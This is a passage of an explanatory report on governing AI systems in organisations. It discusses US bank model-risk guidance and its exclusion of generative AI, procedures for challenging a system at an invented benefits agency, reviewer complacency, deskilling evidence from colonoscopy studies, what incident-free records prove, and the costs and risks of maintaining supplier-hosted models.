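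The new definition of a "model" also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that used Robodebt's averaging method could probably treat it as outside the guidance and never ask anyone to challenge it.

### Whether to leave out generative AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as one that scores loan applicants. A bank has to use its own governance to work out suitable controls for anything the guidance excludes.

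There is a decent case for the exclusion. Validators can compare a credit model's forecasts with later defaults. That method doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot that answers the same question in different ways and whose supplier may change it next month. American Banker accepts that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful use of them. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in a speech that regulators need guidance they can adapt as the technology changes (ABA Banking Journal, *Bowman*, 2026).

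The same opinion piece objects that regulators removed one framework without providing another. It points to groups of agents in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread through a whole process with nobody clearly accountable. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must face the risks even if fast progress makes definitive guidance impractical.

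The case for the exclusion is much stronger for testing methods than for effective challenge. Even if nobody yet knows the best way to validate an agent that moves customers' money, a bank can decide who may object to the agent, make sure that person doesn't depend on its success, and give them the power to restrict it. These arrangements still apply when a new model comes out.

When the OCC announced the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), it said that it and the other regulators would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there was no sign of it by the end of November 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did publish a request for information that touches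 on AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' IT, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

Unnamed sources told CNA that examiners were already asking banks about human oversight and "kill switches". By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the questions covered how banks limit AI agents, approve their actions and shut them down. In September, state supervisors published their own guide for examiners, which covers named owners, routes for escalation and reports to the board but creates no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework*.

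On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", as the Trump administration does. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports the OCC's position that a human reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what a system does. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation.

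That restores much of effective challenge for the systems SR 26-2 left out, but only as something examiners may ask about. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that departing from the framework is not in itself grounds for a formal supervisory finding. A bank that wants its critics to have the power to change decisions will therefore have to write that power into its own rules.

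### From an objection to a decision

The hypothetical agency could set out its own rules for challenges on one page. Claimants, advisers and anyone who works with a system could raise a challenge. They would only have to say what they think is wrong and why it matters, because people who see a problem often can't prove it without figures that the agency holds.

| Working day | What happens at the invented agency |
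|---|---|
| By day 2 | The chief risk officer's staff decide whether the objection is about one claim or about the system |
| By day 10 | The owner hands over the evidence that the challenger asks for |
| By day 20 | The owner accepts or rejects the challenge in writing, with reasons |
| By day 30 | If the challenger disagrees, the deputy director decides |
| Next meeting | If the chief risk officer still objects, the board decides |

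The evidence should include results from the random sample, complaints, successful appeals, the supplier's test reports and any legal advice, including drafts. Claimants and their advisers can't see other people's files or privileged advice, so the chief risk officer's staff examine these for them. If the owner misses a deadline, the challenge automatically goes up a level, so that an owner can't block it by failing to respond.

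Thirty working days is a long time for somebody without an income. Each week, about 131 people with correct claims have their payments held, so about 785 more would be affected before the deputy director decided. The chief risk officer therefore needs to be able to suspend the disputed use on the first day, which here would mean paying flagged claims as normal while caseworkers continue to check them.

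When a disagreement reaches the board, members should read the challenger's own page alongside the owner's answer. If the owner's staff summarize that page instead, "we are withholding money from 6,800 people who are entitled to it" might become "some stakeholders have raised concerns about payment timing". Board members will seldom be able to judge the technical points, so they also need a short opinion from someone who neither built nor uses the system. They then choose between the two positions and record their reasons.

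Most challenges will fail, many of them rightly. Suppose a caseworker suspects that the system misses errors in claims from carers. Staff check 60 of these claims that the system didn't flag and find one error, so the owner rejects the challenge. Rejecting it may be reasonable, but one error in 60 is compatible with a true error rate of almost 9% (the upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval). The record of the challenge might look like this.

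| Field | Entry at the invented agency |
|---|---|
| Challenge | The system misses errors in carers' claims |
| Evidence | One serious error in 60 unflagged claims |
| Decision | Rejected by the head of claims |
| Reason | Too few errors to justify changing the system |
| What would reopen it | Two more errors among carers in the monthly samples, a tribunal ruling, or the same objection from someone else |
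| Next look | In six months, or when the owner changes |

The most useful part of the record is a statement of what would reopen the question, because the owner has to commit to it before the next bad news arrives. The agency should also keep withdrawn challenges and advice that never gets beyond a draft. If the department behind Robodebt had kept such a record where outsiders could see it, each new critic would have learned of the earlier ones.

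### Where challenges come from

An organisation can get criticism from several places, and each tends to be short of something.

| Source | What it is good at | What it tends to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation team | Rerunning the system and testing alternatives | Standing against a profitable or popular system |
| Internal audit | Checking whether challenge happens, and telling the board | Technical expertise |
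| Outside reviewers | Distance from managers and office politics | Knowledge of the work, and influence after they leave |
| Staff reporting channel | Noticing how people really use the system | Protection, and access to figures |
| Appeals | Facts about a person's own case | Power over the cases of people who don't appeal |

The 2011 guidance clearly separates the first two. Validators test the model, while auditors check whether the validators are competent, objective and listened to. Anyone in the audit department who helps to validate a model shouldn't assess the overall arrangements, since they would be assessing their own work. A small agency may struggle to keep these roles apart, but it could arrange for a neighbouring agency to do the audit.

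Outside reviewers, including the evaluators some AI developers have agreed to admit, can ask questions that an employee could not ask without damaging their career. But they cost money and need time to learn the organisation's data and systems. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that hires outside reviewers also needs someone inside who can understand the results and make sure managers address them. An agency with no expertise of its own can buy a report but may be unable to judge its quality.

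A reporting channel for staff should lead to the chief risk officer rather than the head of claims, and should accept anonymous reports. But nobody can ask an anonymous writer for details. A better arrangement might let staff give their names to the chief risk officer alone, with a promise of an answer by a fixed date, since people soon stop using a channel if they hear nothing back.

Appeals bring in the people with the most at stake, but an agency has to review them together to learn from them. Suppose its caseworkers wrongly treat 960 correct claims as errors in a year, as the overworked team in the earlier example did, and one in twenty of the affected claimants appeals. The agency would receive 48 appeals, fewer than one a week, spread over several offices, so each would look like an isolated mistake.

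If someone spends 15 minutes on each of the year's 48 appeals and records why the claimant won or lost, the work takes 12 hours. The agency could treat five successful appeals on the same ground as a challenge to the system, even if nobody has challenged the system directly. A ruling that the method itself is unlawful should count as a challenge immediately, which is the rule Robodebt most obviously needed. If the challenge succeeds, the agency also has to find and correct the other 912 cases.

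### Cost, delay and distance from the work

Managers often complain that independent challenge is slow and expensive, and that it gives decisions to people who don't know the job. The evidence that its benefits outweigh these drawbacks is limited. Robodebt and the GPT-4o update show what can happen when critics lack power, but people remember such cases because the critics were right, and there are no inquiry reports about useful systems that a cautious validator delayed for a year.

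The workload at the invented agency looks manageable. A full review of its six high-ranking systems takes 480 hours. If staff raise 20 challenges a year and each takes 12 hours to investigate, that adds 240 hours, for a total of 720. One post provides 1,200 hours a year for such tasks, so this work would fill 60% of a post, compared with the 2.8 caseworkers who check flags. These figures are again guesses. One part-time validator can hardly be an expert on six systems, so the agency might do better to share a small team with others.

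Delay is a more serious problem, partly because validators may be blamed for approving a harmful system but, if they block a good one, rarely hear from the people it would have helped. The agency can counter this by requiring anyone who wants to stop a system to estimate who would be worse off without it, and by how much. It can also let a disputed use continue during the argument if any harm would be small and easy to put right.

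As for distance, the 2011 guidance says that developers and users may be best placed to do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviews it critically and does further checks. It also says validators should know the business that uses the model. A validator at the agency could spend a week each year checking claims alongside the caseworkers. An experienced caseworker could also join the validation team for six months, but would then go back to work for the head of claims, whose system they may have criticised. The chief risk officer should therefore write the caseworker's appraisal for that period and have a say in their next promotion.

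## Finding weaknesses that good results hide

People with the standing to challenge a system still need a reason to do so, and after several good years they may not have one. Suppose the invented agency has reported a precision of 32% and a sensitivity of 80% every year since launch. In that time, the caseworkers who could find errors without the system have retired, the manager has postponed training three times, and nobody has tested the written rules for working without the system. The agency would still handle an ordinary week well, but it would cope much worse if the system failed.

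The agency's routine figures don't show this fragility. It can develop in several ways, most of which leave signs the agency can look for before anything goes wrong.

### When accuracy improves and harm grows

Suppose a system makes 100,000 recommendations a year, and people check each one before acting on it. Over three years, the supplier improves the system and the people checking become less careful.

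| | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 500 |
| System's accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 900 | 200 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 300 |

The system makes half as many errors, yet three times as many get through. If *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, then:

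$$\text{errors that get through} = N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

The supplier halved *e*, but the share of errors that reviewers missed rose sixfold, from 10% to 60%. Reviewers could have been a little less careful without making anyone worse off, because catching 400 of the 500 errors (80%) would have kept the number getting through at 100.

A manager could easily misread the fall in corrections from 900 to 200, because one would hope to see a fall as a system improves. Reviewers as careful as before would have made 450 corrections, but a manager who doesn't know there were 500 errors can't tell that 200 is too few.

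The fall from 90% to 40% is an illustration, and there is little direct evidence on how checking changes over several years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during a bowel examination when AI was also looking for growths. In the other, physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both suggest that people look less carefully when they expect help, but neither followed the same people for years.

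In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "calibration debt" to mean a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. They argue that repeated satisfactory use builds trust, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. If the reviewers in the example never reject a correct recommendation, they accept 99.1% of recommendations in the first year, although only 99.0% are correct. In the fourth year they accept 99.8%, although only 99.5% are correct. The gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which means reviewers accept 200 more wrong recommendations in the fourth year than in the first.

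The idea is useful for deciding what to measure, but it isn't evidence of how common the problem is. Kasneci and Kasneci describe their article as a perspective, not a study of prevalence, and their graph of reliance growing faster than evidence is a sketch without data. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated their proposed indicators for general use. The word "debt" may also mislead, since improvements in a system could justify greater reliance on it. To check whether they do, an organisation has to measure how often the system is right, and it often lacks the ground truth for this.

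One of their indicators is the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch. The invented agency's caseworkers caught 70 of 100. If they catch 55 of 100 equally difficult errors a year later, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a fall to 62 could easily be due to chance. The agency should repeat the test every year and compare the results across all years, since a slow decline may not show up from one year to the next.

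### The capability trap

Reviewers may also get worse because their organisation has stopped investing in them. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how this can happen without anyone intending it. Repenning and Sterman studied improvement programmes at more than a dozen organisations, in industries from cars to telecommunications.

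In Repenning and Sterman's model, performance depends on the time people spend working and the capability of the process they use. An extra hour of work raises output for that hour only, whereas an hour spent on training or fixing the cause of a fault can make every later hour more productive. But the benefits of improvement and the damage from neglect both take time to appear, so a manager who postpones maintenance gets a "grace period" in which output rises and costs fall.

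Suppose a team at the invented agency has 100 hours a week. It spends 80 on claims and 20 on upkeep, which includes training, checking the random sample, reading appeals and updating the written guidance. To clear a backlog, the manager moves 15 hours from upkeep to claims. The team's output is its hours on claims multiplied by its capability, which starts at 1 and then falls by 5% a month.

| | Operating hours | Capability | Output |
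|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 1.00 | 80.0 |
| Just after the change | 95 | 1.00 | 95.0 |
| After 1 month | 95 | 0.95 | 90.3 |
| After 2 months | 95 | 0.90 | 85.7 |
| After 3 months | 95 | 0.86 | 81.5 |
| After 4 months | 95 | 0.81 | 77.4 |

Output immediately rises by almost a fifth, but it drops below its old level in the fourth month. By the end of the seventh month, the team has done less work in total than if the manager had left the hours alone. The manager now faces a new shortfall and may respond by cutting the last five hours of upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap, because low capability creates the pressure that stops people from rebuilding it.

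Managers tend to draw the wrong lesson from experience. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager puts pressure on staff and gets the equivalent of six more productive hours a week from each. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web surfing, and the other four from skipped training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six hours and concludes that people had been slacking. When performance falls months later, the obvious response is to apply more pressure. Staff may also hide their shortcuts and problems, as at one company where engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

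Du Pont, a chemicals company, found in 1991 that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but that its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. A team there built a game in which employees ran a simulated plant and saw that more planned maintenance makes results worse before it makes them better. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

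BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same approach. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, as managers who had played the game expected. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years but had believed they had no time.

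These are success stories, based partly on figures from people involved in the programmes, and Du Pont did not choose the participating plants at random. *The Capability Trap* suggests that the same cycle contributed to the fatal collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis and to problems in US health care, so the idea may apply well beyond factories. It is reasonable to guess that it also describes organisations that use AI, but nobody seems to have tested this.

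The trap may be worse in an office that uses AI, because neglect may never reduce output. When a neglected pump breaks down, output falls until somebody has to act, but a caseworker with outdated training can close as many claims as before while getting more of them wrong. The agency should therefore compare the hours it planned for upkeep with the hours staff spent on it, and check how long the oldest postponed task has been waiting. If the team planned 20 hours a week and spent five, that is a warning even if it has met every other target.

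### How deviations become normal

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces how engineers and managers had treated O-ring damage on earlier flights.

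The design did not allow for any such damage. But when the shuttle returned safely despite it, the people responsible analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. They came to expect that much damage, and when later damage was somewhat worse, they compared it with the earlier damage instead of the original design. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in such cold weather. Like OpenAI's testers, they could not prove their case, and their managers overruled them.

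Vaughan found that people had largely followed NASA's procedures, which suggests that stricter rules may not prevent such accidents.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gives a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation has to avoid running out of money, overloading its staff and causing an accident. Managers look for savings and staff look for easier ways to work, so both tend to push the organisation towards the safety boundary. People usually notice when money is short or the workload is too high. But each step towards the safety boundary can seem reasonable, and they may not discover where it was until they have crossed it.

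At the invented agency, caseworkers are supposed to compare the income on each flagged claim with a payslip. In a busy week, the manager lets them skip this for claimants who declare the same income as last year. Nobody complains, so the manager extends the exception to small changes in income. A year later, new caseworkers learn only the shortened procedure, and the agency rewrites its written procedure to match, so an auditor who compares the two will find full compliance.

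The auditor should compare current practice with the procedure in force at launch and ask why any safeguards have disappeared. A test in which a safeguard caught nothing is a much better reason for dropping it than the absence of problems since it was dropped. The agency can also give every exception an expiry date and count how many it has renewed without new evidence.

A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not because of luck or a late correction, ought to interrupt this process, but experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that it can reinforce it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, and only the outcome differed. People judged the manager about as favourably when the mission escaped failure by luck as when it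 simply succeeded, and more favourably than when it failed.

Dillon and Tinsley also had people make decisions for a simulated Mars rover. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who did not. The same odds felt less dangerous to them, though they did not seem to think the odds had improved. Nobody in these experiments faced a real loss, so the effect might differ where an error could cost someone their income.

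In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that a near miss made people more complacent if they saw it as a disaster avoided, and more careful if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. So the wording of a report could matter. "Error corrected before payment" sounds like a success. "The claimant would have lost her rent money if she had not happened to phone that morning" describes the same event and is more likely to make someone act.

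For each near miss, the agency should record what prevented the harm. If staff report 40 near misses in a year, and planned checks prevented harm in 30 of them but only luck did in the other 10, the agency should worry about those 10. The total is harder to interpret, because a fall from 40 reports to 15 could mean that the work has become safer or that staff are reporting fewer of the near misses they see.

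### Skills that fade while the tool works

If an AI system fails or makes a mistake, people need to be able to do its work themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

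In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Polish clinics | Examinations | Detection rate |
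|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A clinic that compared only the days with and without AI would have found a benefit of 2.9 points, although both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials could have arisen this way, if using AI had made doctors worse without it. However, the difference between 28.4% and the 25.3% recorded with AI was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the study doesn't establish that the clinics did worse with AI than before it.

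The study has serious weaknesses. It did not randomly assign doctors and patients to the two periods. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says this extra work could have lowered detection by itself. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

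The later patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the rate should have risen slightly if nothing else had changed, which makes the result more convincing. Doctors found just as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which counts against it, but these were rare enough that the study could have missed a real change.

Later research is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

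| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. The groups' confidence intervals, 0.79 to 1.34 and 0.76 to 1.12, exclude a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, where the odds ratio was 0.69. But the studies measured detection differently. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and improvement from two years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill in their group. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline without AI, but practice could have hidden a loss of skill there too.

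The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. This affects how a hospital prepares for an AI failure. If the AI stops for an afternoon, doctors are in much the same position as those in Poland and may examine patients less carefully than they did before AI, but their performance may recover on its own during an outage of several months.

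*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. There is more evidence on the benefits of keeping the AI on. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill. That result doesn't show how these doctors would perform without the AI.

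A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if AI improves its results. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Added to the Polish starting rate of 28.4%, this would give 36.5% with AI. If unaided detection fell to 22.4%, the hospital would still find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But if doctors with AI detected adenomas at only the Polish clinics' rate of 25.3%, the hospital would do worse than before however often it used AI. The case for accepting the loss therefore depends on comparing performance with AI to performance before AI was introduced.

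*Cognitive Debt (2026)* offers an economic model of how such losses could build up. In the model, people hand reasoning over to AI because the benefit is immediate and the harm comes later, and calm periods encourage them to hand over more. The model shows how sensible individual choices could produce a fragile system, but not that they have. It also assumes that AI's capabilities stay the same, but AI might improve faster than people's skills decline.

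The paper proposes requiring audits of how well people perform unaided. The invented agency could hide the system's flags for one day a month and have caseworkers choose and check claims by the written rules. A hospital would need about 650 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Few doctors do that many in a few months, so the hospital would have to combine results across doctors and could easily miss a decline in one of them.

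### What a quiet period proves

An organisation that has gone five years without a serious incident has some evidence that its system is safe, but less than most people would assume. Suppose incidents happen independently at a constant average rate of *λ* a year. The chance of having none in *T* years is then:

$$P(\text{none in } T \text{ years}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *λ*:

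$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

After five years without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. The true rate may be far lower, but this record alone can't rule out any rate below the bound.

The calculation assumes that the organisation detects every incident. If it detects only a share *d* of them, it observes a rate of *dλ*, and the bound on *λ* becomes 3/(*dT*).

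| Years without a known incident | Detects all | Detects half | Detects one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 a year | 6.0 a year | 15.0 a year |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Detection may also get worse during the quiet period. If the agency would have detected 90% of incidents in the first year, then 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, its five years provide as much evidence as 2.5 years of perfect detection (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1). The bound is therefore 1.2 a year. The last two years look as quiet as the first two but provide a quarter as much evidence.

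A constant incident rate is a strong assumption for an AI system, because the supplier may replace the model, and years with the old version may be poor evidence about the new one. If the model changes every three months, the organisation has at most three months of directly relevant experience, and the upper bound is 12 incidents a year. It can tighten the bound by pooling records with other organisations. If twenty agencies each use the same version in the same way for a year without an incident, the bound is 0.15 incidents per agency a year, as long as all of them would have noticed and reported one.

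The same reasoning works for launches instead of years. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per launch. NASA had other evidence about the shuttle's safety, but that evidence included the damaged seals.

### When a good record reflects real strength

A quiet year can reflect good safety practice rather than hidden weakness. From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They argued that these "high-reliability organisations" achieve their good records by training constantly, keeping spare capacity and letting whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do.

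*Managing the Unexpected*, by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes a seaman on an aircraft carrier who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders diverted incoming aircraft, had the crew search the deck and later praised him at a ceremony. An organisation like that may have few accidents because its people take small problems seriously. Kasneci and Kasneci draw on the same research to recommend that organisations learn from anomalies, recoveries and workarounds as well as from accidents.

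This research largely started with organisations that had good records and described what they did, but others might do the same things and still have accidents. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines US nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident and seemed highly reliable. He found a series of close calls, and pressures that discouraged people from reporting and learning from them. A benefits office also may not find out whether a decision was right as quickly as an aircraft carrier's crew finds out whether a landing has gone well.

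A good record does little to distinguish strong organisations from fragile ones. Suppose a strong agency averages 0.2 serious incidents a year and detects 90% of them, while a fragile one averages 0.6 and detects 20%. The chance of three years without a known incident is 58% at the strong agency and 70% at the fragile one. Because the fragile agency is more likely to have a clean record, a board that sees only that record should become slightly more suspicious.

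Inserting ten realistic failures would distinguish the two agencies far better. If each agency detects these at the same rate as real incidents, the strong one has a 93% chance of catching at least eight, and the fragile one has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance. The numbers are invented, and real agencies would differ less sharply, but a board learns much more from seeing how an organisation handles a problem than from hearing that it hasn't had any.

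The board can also ask for evidence that would be hard for a fragile organisation to produce. A strong agency should be able to describe recent near misses and what it changed after them, show that staff did the planned upkeep in its busiest month, and report how well caseworkers do without the system. It should also know which tasks only its supplier can still do. If managers respond only by pointing to the clean record, the board still doesn't know whether the agency could cope with a failure.

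## Maintaining, replacing and retiring a system

An AI system needs regular work even if nobody is trying to improve it. At the invented benefits agency, the application form and the law change, staff leave, and the supplier replaces the model. Any of these changes can break something that used to work.

*Technical debt* is software engineers' term for the later work that a shortcut creates. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues, then at Google, applied the idea to machine learning. It argued that the learned model is only a small part of a working system, and that much of the upkeep comes from the surrounding parts, such as the code that collects and prepares data. Changing one input can also alter how the model uses all the others, so engineers can't safely change one part and ignore the rest.

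The paper also warns of "undeclared consumers", people or programs that use a system's output without its owner knowing. If the agency's fraud team copies flags into its own spreadsheet, a new threshold for flags changes the fraud team's work too, but the system's owner doesn't know to tell them. These arguments come from experience at one company, and the paper doesn't measure what such debt costs.

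Many organisations now build on a general-purpose model that another company runs. They have no model to retrain, but they have to maintain a prompt (the written instructions the model receives) and depend on the supplier for much else. OpenAI let customers store prompts and run tests on its platform, then announced in June 2026 that both services would close on 30 November. Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working when the company withdraws the model they are based on. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers can't start new fine-tuning through the self-serve platform. A customer who used all of these services would have to replace the model, the prompt store and the tests needed to check the new model.

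### What upkeep costs

There seem to be no good figures for the yearly cost of maintaining an AI system. The available estimates come from analysts and mostly concern getting systems into use. In ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, David Menninger of the research firm ISG says that only about a third of the 1,200 AI uses the firm studied had reached production. He adds that finishing the work will cost, on average, twice what companies have already spent. The article also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI governance software will rise from $275 million in 2026 to $462 million in 2027. Neither estimate would help the invented agency set a maintenance budget.

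It could instead list the tasks and estimate the hours.

| Upkeep at the invented agency | What it involves | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections | Checking every field after a change to the form or the payment records | 100 |
| Random sample | Checking 1,300 unflagged claims | 433 |
| Test of reviewers | Checking 200 made-up claims | 67 |
| Supplier updates | Two a year, at 150 hours each | 300 |
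| Security | Installing fixes and reviewing who has access | 80 |
| Documentation | Updating the prompt history, known faults and inventory entry | 60 |
| Succession | Training deputies for the analyst and the owner | 160 |
| Total | | 1,200 |

That adds one full-time post to the 2.8 caseworkers who check flags. Several of the hours are guesses, but a budget that covers only the licence would be far too small.

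Succession planning is easy to cut because the effect isn't felt until somebody leaves. If only one analyst understands the system and has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the agency has a 15% chance of losing that knowledge that year. If the agency also has a trained deputy, who is equally likely to leave and does so independently of the analyst, the chance of losing both in the same year is about 2%. The agency can check whether the deputy is ready by having them produce the monthly figures while the analyst is on holiday.

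The model's price may matter much less than staff time. Suppose the agency's system runs on GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's technical blog post *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the recommended replacement costs $1.00 instead of $0.25 per million input tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and $5.00 instead of $2.00 per million output tokens. If each of the 200,000 claims takes 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the agency's yearly bill for the model rises from $700 to $2,500. The supplier that built the system would charge more than this, but the extra $1,800 would pay for very little of a caseworker's time.

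### When a supplier withdraws a model

Suppliers withdraw models on their own timetable, often little more than a year after release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. An earlier version, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice. It also promised that each model would remain available until a stated date at least a year after launch. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. But it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its page doesn't explain why.

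| Model | Notice given | Withdrawal date | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

Customers may get no notice if a government intervenes. On 12 June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to The Free Press Journal, the order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals inside or outside the country. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide.

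*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce, so customers can hardly assume that they won't lose access again.

A customer can also lose a model because of a dispute between two other companies. Cursor, a tool for writing software, offers its users models from several developers. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) that it did not trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. It proposed to end access on 12 November and to supply no new models in the meantime. It said this 76-day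 notice was the longest the contract provided.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, the companies announced a new agreement, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which uses Cursor's new name. This was a near miss for people who did nothing, because only a late deal in which they had no say protected them, even if those who spent the autumn moving to another model may feel that they wasted the effort.

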